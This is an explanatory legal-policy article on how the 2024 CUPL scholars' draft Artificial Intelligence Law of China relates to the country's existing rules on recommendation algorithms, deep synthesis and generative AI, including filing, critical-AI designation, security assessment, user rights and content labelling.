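# How the CUPL scholars' draft AI Law builds on China's algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules

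## The rules China already had, and the draft law that followed them

The Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars) is an unofficial proposal for a national AI law. Seven Chinese experts, led by Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), wrote the draft, which appeared on 16 March 2024. China had no general AI law at the time, but it had three sets of binding rules, on recommendation algorithms, on deepfakes and other synthetic media, and on generative AI. It also had a system for companies to file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Much of the draft can be understood only alongside those rules.

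The leader of the seven drafters came from CUPL, and the other six worked elsewhere. Five of those six were legal academics: Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. The sixth, Cheng Ying, was a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry co-signed all three existing rules.

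Zhang, Yang and colleagues' (2024) *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* has 96 articles in nine chapters: general provisions, development and promotion, users' rights, duties of developers and providers, supervision, special uses such as courts and medicine, international cooperation, legal liability, and supplementary provisions. The last article leaves the date of entry into force blank. The group released the text through the WeChat account of a research institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, a channel Chinese lawmakers do not use for bills. The header of the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", but the words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars" in the title describe its status more accurately.

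### Where the three rules rank

Chinese legislation is ranked, and a lower text may not contradict a higher one. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws (法律), such as the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which rank below laws. Ministries and regulators issue departmental rules (部门规章), which rank below both but still bind companies. The three rules on algorithms and AI are departmental rules, but the scholars' draft would be a law if the legislature ever adopted something like it.

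Official documents support this. 国家网信办's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the notice with which CAC (国家网信办) and three other bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, lists the three rules alongside the Cybersecurity Law as examples of "laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, likewise places China's AI rules beneath the country's basic laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Under a clause in each of the two earlier rules, a law or administrative regulation prevails where it provides otherwise. A rule's rank limits the penalties and licensing requirements it can set, so rank matters a good deal to what a new law could change.

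### Three rules in eighteen months

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions came first and took effect on 1 March 2022. CAC issued them with three other bodies: the market regulator (the State Administration for Market Regulation) and the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology. In the English version, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 2 covers five kinds of algorithm that provide information to users:

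- generative or synthetic algorithms
- personalised recommendation
- ranking and selection
- search filtering
- dispatching and decision-making

This scope includes short-video feeds and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. The regulators worried that platforms could use such systems to get people addicted to a feed, charge them different prices based on their shopping habits, manipulate the list of trending topics, or reduce workers' pay and rest time. An earlier version gave the other three bodies no role in administering the rules. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, suggests that the addition of the market regulator explains a new article against monopolistic conduct.

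The next rule, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, covers deepfakes and has been in force since 10 January 2023. CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security signed the official text, 国家网信办's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, and the Provisions apply to any internet information service in mainland China that does this. 解 and colleagues give short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols as examples, and point out that the Provisions also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. The underlying concern was authenticity, and Article 17, in the English text hosted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, covers services that "may cause confusion or misrecognition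 among the public", including chat programs that simulate a person and tools that imitate a voice.

After ChatGPT appeared, CAC published a draft rule on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version, the Interim Measures, three months later. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) remarks on this pace. The Interim Measures have been in force since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued the official text, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023): CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The list of issuers is longer than for the two earlier rules, which fits the Measures' broader purpose. The first article puts the healthy development of generative AI ahead of its regulated use, and it cites the Law on Progress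 of Science and Technology, which the earlier rules do not.

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China, which includes almost every consumer chatbot. They do not apply to a university or company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to that public, so a lot of research and in-house use is exempt.

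Each later rule uses the filing procedure from the first. According to Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to follow the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions for filing, changes and cancellation, and extends those steps to technical supporters. 解 and 赵 explain that Article 17 of the Interim Measures does much the same for generative AI and adds a security assessment. A public chatbot can fall under all three rules, because the 2022 list already included "generative or synthetic" algorithms.

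On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. 解 and 赵 quote the operator's explanation to developers, which told them to comply with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Because the rules overlap, the operator was already applying the deepfake rule to chatbots.

### Algorithm filing, step by step

Filing (备案) means giving a regulator required information about a service and receiving a record number. It is legally different from a licence, which a company must have before it may act.

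Providers must file their algorithms only if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", a condition that all three rules share. The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions do not define the phrase. CAC's 2018 rules on security assessment partly clarify it by listing forums, microblogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video and livestreaming, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to act. That last category is so broad that a company with a large public audience has little room to argue that it falls outside.

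The public-opinion test measures a system's influence over what people think and do, not its other dangers, so a model used to run a factory would ordinarily not meet it. Article 23 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions requires regulators to grade services by public-opinion attributes, content type, number of users, importance of the data and degree of interference in users' behaviour, but only the public-opinion attributes trigger filing. The scholars' draft instead starts with a category of "critical AI" that depends on use, effect on people and the scale of the model.

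A provider that meets the test submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and the content that it intends to make public. The time limits are in Articles 24 and 25 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | Provider | 10 working days from the start of the service |
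| Decision on the filing | National or provincial CAC office | 30 working days |
| Change to filed information | Provider | 10 working days from the change |
| Cancellation | Provider | 20 working days from the end of the service |

The filing period in the first line of the table starts when the provider begins to offer the service, so the text of Article 24 allows a company to launch first and file afterwards.

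The text of Article 25 also gives the regulator a limited role. The CAC office must record the filing, issue a number and publish the entry if the materials are complete, and must refuse and explain why if they are not. The article contains no other ground for refusal, such as a finding that the algorithm is harmful. Once the filing is accepted, the provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. CAC can cancel a filing obtained with false materials, and it also cancels filings after serious violations that lead, for example, to the closure of a website.

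Article 27 requires the same group of providers to complete a security assessment in addition to filing, and leaves the details to other state regulations.

Press coverage tends to describe the outcome in stronger terms. Feng's South China Morning Post article *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* called the August 2024 entries "approvals" and the lists "whitelists". Those terms are stronger than the text of the 2022 rule supports, although a company without a number may see its position that way.

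The filing portal opened on the day the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions took effect. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) explained that companies could submit and track filings there and ordinary users could look them up. CAC (国家网信办) closed that system on 9 November 2026. The replacement it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) handles filings for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain in one place, but the notice does not change the separate duties that apply to each.

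### Generative AI service filing

Public generative AI services go through a second, more demanding review, which the industry often calls large-model filing. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, describe the result as "dual filing": a generative product needs both the algorithm filing and the generative AI service filing. Products with no generative function need only the algorithm filing.

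The second, heavier filing has a thinner legal basis than one would expect. Yin and colleagues trace it to the Interim Measures, and CAC's notices cite the Measures in general terms. But Article 17 of the Measures mentions only a security assessment and the 2022 algorithm filing, not a second filing with its own register. The regulators most likely built the review out of the security assessment and then gave it the name and form of a filing.

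The two filings also differ in timing. A company can file its algorithm after launch, but in practice it completes the generative AI service filing before opening the service to the public. It applies through the CAC office where it is based, and the record ends up with the national CAC, so lawyers speak of a provincial filing while the official count is national.

Regulators also look at what the model does. About two weeks before the scholars published their draft, China's national cybersecurity standards committee released TC260-003, a technical document for the assessments companies submit. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it should not answer. Another set contains questions it should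 not refuse, so that a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that declines everything. Algorithm filing, by comparison, relies on a form and a self-assessment report.

Many companies do not train their own model. If an app directly calls a model that has already completed the filing, through an API (a connection between two programs) or otherwise, the developer can use a lighter procedure called registration (登记) with the local CAC office. In Beijing, such an app can go online once it is registered, according to 网信北京's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), a notice from the city's CAC office announcing 106 newly registered apps. Once live, an app must display the name and the filing or launch number of the model it uses, in a prominent place or on its product details page.

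By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the latest official totals in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one built for human-like interaction.

The register was far smaller when the scholars were writing. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives CAC figures of 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. In August 2024, the registers held 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms, 446 information service algorithms and 188 generative AI services. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) lists 748 generative AI filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025. New registrations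 have since outnumbered new filings, by 520 to 497 in the first ten months of 2026 and by 224 to 133 in September and October alone. More of the new services now reach the public through registration, the lighter procedure, using a model that another company has already taken through the full review.

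## Filing and security assessment under the draft

The three rules require a company to file based on its service's influence on the public. Under the scholars' draft, the main filing duty applies to providers of "critical AI" (关键人工智能), a category the three rules do not contain. The duty begins only when the authorities tell a company that it is in this category. The draft also requires a security assessment from almost everyone who develops or provides AI, whether or not they have to file.

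### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues lists four kinds of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on personal rights and interests, such as a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models (general models on which other companies build applications) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use
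- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

The draft does not contain the public-opinion test. That test and Article 50 both cover systems that are very large and open to the public, such as leading chatbots, but they can give opposite results for other systems. For example, the three rules do not require a filing for software that helps run a power grid, because it gives nobody a way to express opinions. Article 50 would classify the same software as critical AI.

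The draft's category of critical AI closely resembles critical information infrastructure under the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. That infrastructure consists of networks and systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public interest. The law puts extra duties on its operators. Once the authorities have identified the infrastructure and notified them, operators must set up a dedicated security body, build security measures alongside the system itself, and assess the risks at least once a year. Articles 51 to 54 of the draft impose much the same duties for critical AI.

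Six of the seven drafters explained their thinking in a set of short essays, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). None of them names the infrastructure regime as the model, so the link is an inference from the wording, although Yang writes that an AI law should be consistent with the Cybersecurity Law. The drafters themselves extended the idea from infrastructure to people's rights and to large models.

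The draft also covers more kinds of technology. The three rules apply to internet information services, while the draft applies to AI "products and services". Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, says the earlier rules are narrower because CAC's remit is regulating the internet. Han cites self-driving cars and surgical robots as typical AI products that a national law should cover.

### Who decides that a company must file

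Today a provider judges for itself whether it meets the public-opinion test and, if it does, must file within 10 working days of launch. Article 62 of the draft would make the state responsible for identifying critical AI and announcing the results. Under Article 53, a provider notified that it provides critical AI has 7 working days to register on a national AI supervision platform. The authority then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more materials.

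This moves the risk of a wrong judgment from the company to the regulator. A provider that wrongly decides today that its service has no public-opinion attributes breaks the rules once the 10 days for filing have passed. Under Article 53, it could wait for a notice. But the regulator would have to find the systems itself, because no article requires a company to report that its AI might be critical. Regulators are unlikely to miss a popular chatbot, but they could easily overlook specialist software inside a hospital or bank.

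*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes the arrangement as a flexible, notification-based system in which compliance obligations begin only after designation. This is accurate for the extra duties on critical AI but too broad for the draft as a whole, because ordinary providers also have duties, including a risk assessment before launch.

The late notice also conflicts in practice with Article 51, which requires developers and providers of critical AI to plan, build and use their security measures in step with the AI itself. A company that learns of its status only after launch has already passed the planning and building stages. The infrastructure regime has a similar difficulty in principle, but power grids change more slowly than AI models.

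### Security assessment

Under the three rules, the public-opinion test is the main trigger for both algorithm filing and security assessment. Article 15 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions also requires an assessment from providers and technical supporters whose models or templates generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information, even if the service has no public-opinion attributes.

Article 42 of the draft requires all AI developers and providers to assess security risks before they offer a product or service. The assessment covers possible bias or discrimination, the effects on the public interest and individual rights, and whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. It also covers whether the company has carried out any ethics review that the law requires. A company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party, and must repeat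 it after significant changes. It must also keep the report and a record of how it handled the risks for at least three years.

Article 42 does not require the company to send the report to anyone. For ordinary AI, the regulator would normally see it only during an inspection, under its general power in Article 65 to examine and copy records. Far more companies would have to assess their systems than today, but most of the results would stay in the companies' files.

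Article 54 also requires developers and providers of critical AI to carry out an assessment at least once a year, either themselves or through a third party, correct any problems promptly and report to the regulator. Under Article 62, the authorities conduct their own regular assessments and random inspections of critical AI, and can commission outside audits.

Companies filing generative AI services now work with question banks and pass rates. The draft has no equivalent, but Article 64 provides for a national platform with a common assessment framework, datasets and standards, which companies could connect to for testing. The strictness of an Article 42 assessment would depend heavily on what regulators put on that platform.

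The draft leaves some of its drafters' own concerns unresolved. Cheng Ying reports that companies find that existing model assessments and ethics reviews partly duplicate each other, and recommends a unified system. Article 42 keeps the two separate and requires the assessment to check that the ethics review took place. Cheng also suggests simpler filing for small and medium-sized companies, but neither Article 42 nor Article 53 makes an exception for them.

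### Whether algorithm filing would survive

The second paragraph of Article 53 covers non-critical AI. Where "laws and regulations" require these products and services to file, they must follow the procedures that laws and regulations set. Liu Tianlong's *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), an article on the problems of algorithm filing, quotes the paragraph in Chinese. The term translated as "laws and regulations" is 法律法规, which can be read in two ways.

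On a narrow reading, the paragraph does not cover algorithm filing. In the formal ranking of Chinese legislation, 法规 covers administrative and local regulations but not ministries' rules (规章), and Xu Wei and Zhang Limei's *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024) places all three rules behind algorithm filing in that lower class. The drafters could also have used wider wording, as they did in Article 41, which requires companies to keep logs in line with laws, administrative regulations and "relevant national regulations". That phrase could more easily include ministries' rules.

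On a broad reading, 法律法规 has its everyday meaning of binding rules, and algorithm filing continues for AI that is not critical. Two of the drafters use the words this way. Han calls the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions and the Interim Measures 法规, and Zhao Jingwu, in an essay with Zhou Ruijue, lists them among "current 法律法规".

The draft's terms are not very consistent either. In the English translation, Article 45 refers to information prohibited by "laws and administrative regulations" and Article 47 to content prohibited by "laws and regulations", with no obvious reason for the difference. Under the narrow reading, the paragraph would also have had very little effect in 2024, since Wang and colleagues found no administrative regulation specifically on AI then.

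The drafters probably meant the broad reading, but it is open to challenge because someone who wanted to avoid filing could point to the formal ranking. A legislature that wanted to keep algorithm filing would do better to mention departmental rules explicitly. Even on the narrow reading, the paragraph would only fail to confirm algorithm filing, not abolish it, and the draft has no clause repealing the earlier rules.

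The paragraph keeps existing filing duties for "other" AI products and services, meaning those that are not critical AI. The text does not make clear whether a chatbot that counts as critical AI would register only under the first paragraph or also go through the older filings.

### Five services under the old rules and the draft

The table applies both systems to five examples. The last column is a best estimate, because regulators would have to make the decision.

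| Service | Filing under the three rules | Critical AI under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-video feed | Algorithm filing | Probably not |
| Small face-swap app | Algorithm filing, if it meets the public-opinion test | Probably not |
| Public chatbot on a very large model | Algorithm filing and generative AI service filing | Yes, if the model reaches the required level |
| Hospital diagnostic tool, not offered to the public | None | Probably |
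| Free open-source model | Probably none for publishing the model | No, because Article 95 excludes it |

Short-video feeds are among the main services for which regulators created the existing filing system. They use personalised recommendation, and short video is on CAC's 2018 list of services with public-opinion attributes. The draft's definition of AI includes technology used for recommendation, so a short-video feed needs an Article 42 assessment. But it is not infrastructure or a foundation model, and its effect on users' freedom or dignity would have to be unusually serious to make it critical. Whether it still has to file therefore depends on the second paragraph of Article 53. On the narrow reading of that paragraph, the draft itself would not require the feed to file.

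A **small face-swap app** falls under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and its size does not exempt it from the public-opinion test. The 2018 list, which Liu quotes, includes information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), so an app with a sharing function would probably have to file. It may also need generative AI service filing or the lighter registration, since it produces images for the public. Whether or not it files, it already needs a security assessment because its tools edit faces. Under the draft, it would normally need only the Article 42 assessment and, on the broad reading, its existing filings. Its small size would not rule out designation, because the dignity criterion has no minimum number of users and people can use face-swapping to humiliate someone.

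A company that offers a public chatbot built on a very large model now completes both filings, the more demanding one before launch. Under the draft, the underlying model could count as critical AI, which would require registration, yearly assessments and reports. But registration follows an official notice, and scale of use, one of the criteria for critical AI, is hard to measure before people use the model. If Article 53 replaced the existing filings for critical AI, a new chatbot could launch after only the company's own assessment. Regulators would then have less control over the launch of a large model, but more control afterwards.

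The draft is also unclear about how it would treat a smaller company that builds a chatbot on someone else's critical model. Article 50 classes the foundation model as critical and does not mention the applications that call it. Today the smaller company would use the registration procedure.

**Hospital diagnostic tool.** The draft would extend the filing system furthest in this case. None of the three existing rules requires a filing, because the tool does not serve the public or shape opinion. Under the draft, it fits the second category in Article 50 because it can affect a patient's life, and its provider would face registration and yearly assessments after designation. Article 72 also requires anyone who uses AI in medical services to have the licences the law prescribes, and allows doctors to treat the AI's decision only as a reference. If the hospital built the tool for its own staff,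 regulators would first have to decide whether the hospital was a "provider" or only a "user", because the duty to register applies only to providers.

A developer that only publishes a free open-source model for download offers no service to the public, so it probably has nothing to file today, but a company that runs a public chatbot on the model does have to file. Article 95 of the draft goes further and excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law, along with scientific research and personal or family use. A free open-source model could therefore reach the highest level of computing power in Article 50 without needing registration or an Article 42 assessment.

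Han defends the exclusion by arguing that open-source developers cannot effectively control what others do with their models, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry. This explanation covers providing a model for free and would not extend to a company that sells a service built on it. Article 95 is less precise. The draft does not define "open-source", and Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from a rule on joint liability, an exemption that would be unnecessary if the law did not apply to them at all.

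### Lighter duties, and the missing thresholds

Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting, says the category of critical AI concentrates the heavier duties on a limited group, which reduces the burden on everyone else and leaves ordinary AI companies freer to innovate. Zhang calls China a "leading catcher-up" in AI and considers failing to develop the greatest insecurity. The five cases mostly fit the aim of reducing the burden on ordinary AI, although the Article 42 assessment is a new requirement for most ordinary AI outside the public-opinion test.

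Article 50, however, refers to "a certain level" of computing power and "significant" effects on people without giving a threshold or a method of measurement for either. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), who led a rival proposal, warns in the same collection that unclear risk-grading standards disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. Zhou does not mention Article 50, but the criticism applies to it.

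Under Article 61 of the draft, regulators would write standards for grading AI and adjust them as technology, industries and uses change. Zhang argues that this avoids one-size-fits-all regulation and lets the system keep up with new developments. Xu and Zhang Limei support the general approach with the example of self-driving, which regulators might treat as high-risk at first and move to a lower grade as the technology and roads improve.

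Keeping exact figures out of a national law gives regulators useful flexibility, since a threshold for computing power can soon be out of date. But regulators need a first set of standards before they can adjust them, and Article 61 sets no deadline for producing one. Xu and Zhang Limei find that algorithm grading under the existing rules already suffers from a lack of standards and risks becoming a formality. The notice procedure spares companies from guessing whether they have to register, but it does not help them plan a product two years ahead.

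### Permits and filing in the CASS model law

The CASS proposal draws a sharper line between permits and filings. The state would publish a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit, and everything else would need only a filing. The first version appeared in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives the text in English.

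A company needs the permit before it begins research and development or offers a product. It must be a legal person established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must show that it has qualified staff, security and ethics systems, and emergency procedures. The AI authority has 10 working days for a preliminary review and 45 days to decide, with a possible 10-day extension. If the risks change because of a technical improvement or a new group of users, the company must apply again.

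The second version, published a month after the CUPL scholars' draft, reduced the filing duty. Zhou Hui explains that services outside the negative list would have to file only if they had more than a certain number of users, and that pure research and development would be exempt. Because a company can count its users, it could tell more easily whether it must file than it could under Article 50.

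But the permit provisions have the same weakness as those on critical AI. Experts commenting on the first version in Webster and Zhou's *Forum* noted that it did not explain what would go on the list. One of them, Mingli Shi, warned that a long or vague list could still hold back technology. Another, Hunter Dorwart, expected overlapping filings and security assessments to make compliance harder.

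The CUPL scholars' draft creates no general AI permit. Article 49 requires companies to obtain licences only where laws and administrative regulations already require them. This difference from the CASS model matters most when a system turns out to be dangerous. Under the CASS model, the authority could refuse the system before development began, while under the scholars' draft it would usually act after launch.

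### The dispute over what filing is

The CASS model depends on a clear difference between a permit and a filing, and Chinese scholars do not agree that algorithm filing respects it. Liu sets out four views of its legal nature:

- It is a licence in substance, because an algorithm without a filing cannot enter the market.
- It is an official confirmation, by which the state recognises a provider that has met the requirements.
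- It is a notification, which gives the government information and leaves the provider responsible for any risks.
- It is a factual act, meaning that the authority collects and stores information without directly changing anyone's rights or duties.

The choice matters because a ministry cannot create a licence through a departmental rule, so algorithm filing would have a doubtful legal basis if it were a licence. Liu prefers the fourth view, arguing that officials check only the form of the documents. But Liu also recommends strict review and firm approval before a service launches, which would make filing very close to a licence.

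Liu's practical criticisms are more persuasive. The form covers much the same information whatever the risk, and providers largely choose what to disclose. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, concludes that the authorities do not fully perform their filing duties and that the rules for supervision after filing are incomplete.

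Article 53 would put the filing of critical AI into a national law, which would remove the doubt about its legal rank. It would leave partly unclear what the authority may do with a filing. The text mentions only recording it or asking for more materials, which suggests that the authority could check the documents but not reject a dangerous system.

Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) proposes a different division, with compulsory filing and a substantive review for high-risk algorithms, and filing after launch with continued monitoring for the rest. Wang cites the legal scholar Lin Huanmin's concerns that filing before launch can become de facto approval, and that regulators learn little from a single filing about a model that keeps changing. The yearly assessments in Article 54 would partly address the second concern, but only for critical AI.

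## Duties the draft takes over, adds and leaves out

Filing and security assessment take up only a few articles in each of the three rules. Most of the other articles govern how a company treats its users, its training data and the content its service produces. Zhang and colleagues carried many of these duties into the draft, some almost word for word. Zheng Zhifeng, one of the drafters, describes a future AI law as partly a review and tidying-up of China's existing digital legislation. But the drafters turned some duties into general principles and left others out.

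The table matches the draft's main articles with those in the older rules. "Nearly copied" means that the English translation of the draft follows the official Chinese text of the older rule phrase by phrase, though small differences may come from the translator.

| Duty | Existing article | Draft article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain purpose and main operating mechanisms | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 16 | 6, 33 | Nearly copied; adds limits, risks and remedies |
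| Let users switch off or refuse | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 17 | 35 | Covers all AI, but not "basic functions" |
| Protect minors | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 18 | 38 | Similar; covers all AI |
| Protect the elderly | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 19 | 38 | Partly copied; adds other groups |
| Protect workers | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 20 | 37 | Adds dismissal and privacy; omits pay and orders |
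| No unreasonable differential treatment | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, 21 | 5 | General principle; omits prices |
| Improve training data | Interim Measures, 7 | 45 | Nearly copied; binds developers |
| Guide users | Interim Measures, 10 | 46 | Nearly copied; no duty to publish |
| Act on misuse | Interim Measures, 14 | 46 | Nearly copied |
| Deal with illegal content | Interim Measures, 14 | 47 | Adds prevention; omits retraining |
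| Protect input data and usage records | Interim Measures, 11 | 34 | Nearly copied; also binds developers |
| Add a technical label | Deep Synthesis Provisions, 16 | 48 | Must be invisible and traceable |
| Add a visible label | Deep Synthesis Provisions, 17 | 48 | Similar; omits the list of services |
| Do not remove labels | Deep Synthesis Provisions, 18 | 48 | Nearly copied |

### Duties to users

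Article 16 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions requires providers to publish the "purpose and intent and main operating mechanisms" (目的意图和主要运行机制) of their service. The same phrase appears in Articles 6 and 33 of the draft. Article 33 also requires providers to tell users about the limits and risks of the AI, any licence or filing, and how to seek a remedy. It is weaker in that providers need only give the information "in an appropriate manner", while the Provisions require a prominent notice that a service uses a recommendation algorithm.

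The draft widens the right to switch AI off but adds an exception. Under Article 17 of the algorithm rules, a provider must offer either a version that does not rely on users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Article 35 of the draft gives users a right to refuse any AI, except where it is "part of the basic functions of products and services". A short-video company could argue that personalised recommendation is the basic function of its app. If regulators accepted this, Article 35 would give the app's users less than the algorithm rules have given them since 2022.

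Article 35 is stronger on decisions that significantly affect someone, such as a refused loan. The person can ask for an explanation, reject a decision that AI made alone, and require the provider to decide again with a human involved. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, already gives individuals the first two rights, so Article 35 mainly adds the right to a new decision involving a human.

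The draft's changes for workers would help people such as office staff but could hurt many delivery riders. Article 20 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions applies to companies that assign work by algorithm, such as food delivery platforms, and covers pay, rest, working hours, penalties and how the algorithm distributes orders. Article 37 of the draft applies to "employers", who must tell workers about their use of AI when signing a labour contract and may not punish or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of AI. But the article does not mention pay or the distribution of orders, and many delivery riders have no labour contract with the platform that directs them, so the platform could say that it is not their employer.

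The older rule on pricing prohibits companies from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or terms based on a consumer's preferences and buying habits. Article 5 of the draft keeps the phrase "unreasonable differential treatment" and applies it to everyone who develops, provides or uses AI, but does not mention prices or consumers. A customer who paid more than others would therefore have to show that this broad principle covers the case. Article 32 might help, since it prohibits discrimination based on "economic capacity". The Interim Measures do not list that ground, though they do list nationality, occupation and health, which Article 32 omits.

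For the elderly, Article 38 of the draft keeps the duty to detect and handle online fraud but drops the older rule's references to travel, medical care and shopping. It adds women and people with disabilities to the groups whose needs companies must consider. It also prohibits content and functions that encourage addiction in minors. Article 8 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions bans algorithms that lead users of any age into addiction or overspending, but the draft has no such protection for adults.

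### Training data, illegal content and user records

The draft copies most closely from the Interim Measures. Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to take effective measures to improve the "truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity" (真实性、准确性、客观性、多样性) of training data, and Article 45 of the draft lists the same four qualities in the same order. The draft places this duty on developers instead, which makes sense when one company trains a model and another sells a service built on it. It also requires developers to act if they find prohibited information in the data.

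The draft has narrower rules than the Interim Measures on data labelling, the work of marking up examples for a model to learn from. Article 8 of the Interim Measures requires providers that label data while developing generative AI to set clear rules, check quality and train staff. Article 51 of the draft requires only developers of critical AI to have labelling rules and an audit mechanism, and it does not mention staff training.

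Article 46 takes over most of the provider's duties towards users who might misuse a service. The provider must explain who the service is for and how to use it sensibly. If it discovers a user breaking the law, it must warn them, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service, then keep records and report to the regulator. The Interim Measures list nearly the same steps.

Both the Interim Measures and the draft require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and report it. The Interim Measures also require the provider to correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Article 47 of the draft omits this step, although its general duty to prevent such content might still require it. The draft also leaves out the statement that a generative AI provider carries the responsibility of a content producer, and refers only to "network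 information security obligations".

The draft omits almost all of the political language in the three rules. The Interim Measures require services to uphold core socialist values and prohibit content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, while Article 47 of the draft refers only to false, harmful and other illegal content. The omission makes little difference to content that other laws already prohibit. But Articles 6 and 11 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions also require platforms to spread "positive energy" and to show content that fits mainstream values on home pages, trending lists and pop-ups. A ban on illegal content does not preserve these duties, because they concern which lawful content platforms promote.

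Article 34 repeats the Interim Measures' bans on collecting unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keeping inputs and records that identify users, and unlawfully passing inputs and records to others. It also prohibits companies from using AI to analyse a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit without consent or another legal basis.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The main duty the draft takes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions is labelling. Under Article 16 of the Provisions, a provider must use technical means to label everything its service generates or edits, without affecting how people use it. Under Article 17, the provider must add a prominent label if the content could confuse the public. The article lists services that simulate conversation, imitate voices, generate or alter faces, create realistic virtual scenes, or otherwise generate or significantly alter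 content. Providers of other deep synthesis services must offer users a labelling function. Article 18 bans anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the labels.

Article 48 of the draft has the same structure. Providers must add invisible identifiers (隐式标识) to the content of their AI products and services and set up a way to trace them. They must also add visible identifiers (显式标识) where the AI may cause "confusion or misidentification by the public". The ban on removing identifiers is nearly the same as in Article 18.

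Unlike the draft, the Deep Synthesis Provisions do not require the technical label to be invisible or list tracing as its purpose. The draft also omits the list in Article 17 of the Provisions, so its duty to add visible identifiers could apply to any AI product that confuses people. The draft does not require the visible identifier to be "prominent" (显著), and it adds that the identifier must not affect use, a condition the Provisions apply to the technical label. A company could cite this wording to justify a small identifier in a corner of the screen.

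CAC's labelling measures came out a year after the scholars' draft and took effect on 1 September 2025. They use the same two Chinese terms as the draft, defining visible identifiers as text, sounds or graphics that users can clearly notice, and invisible ones as technical marks in the file data that users cannot easily notice. In its published explanation, CAC says the measures elaborate on the labelling requirements in the three rules, and it does not mention the scholars' draft. The resemblance may therefore come from a common source.

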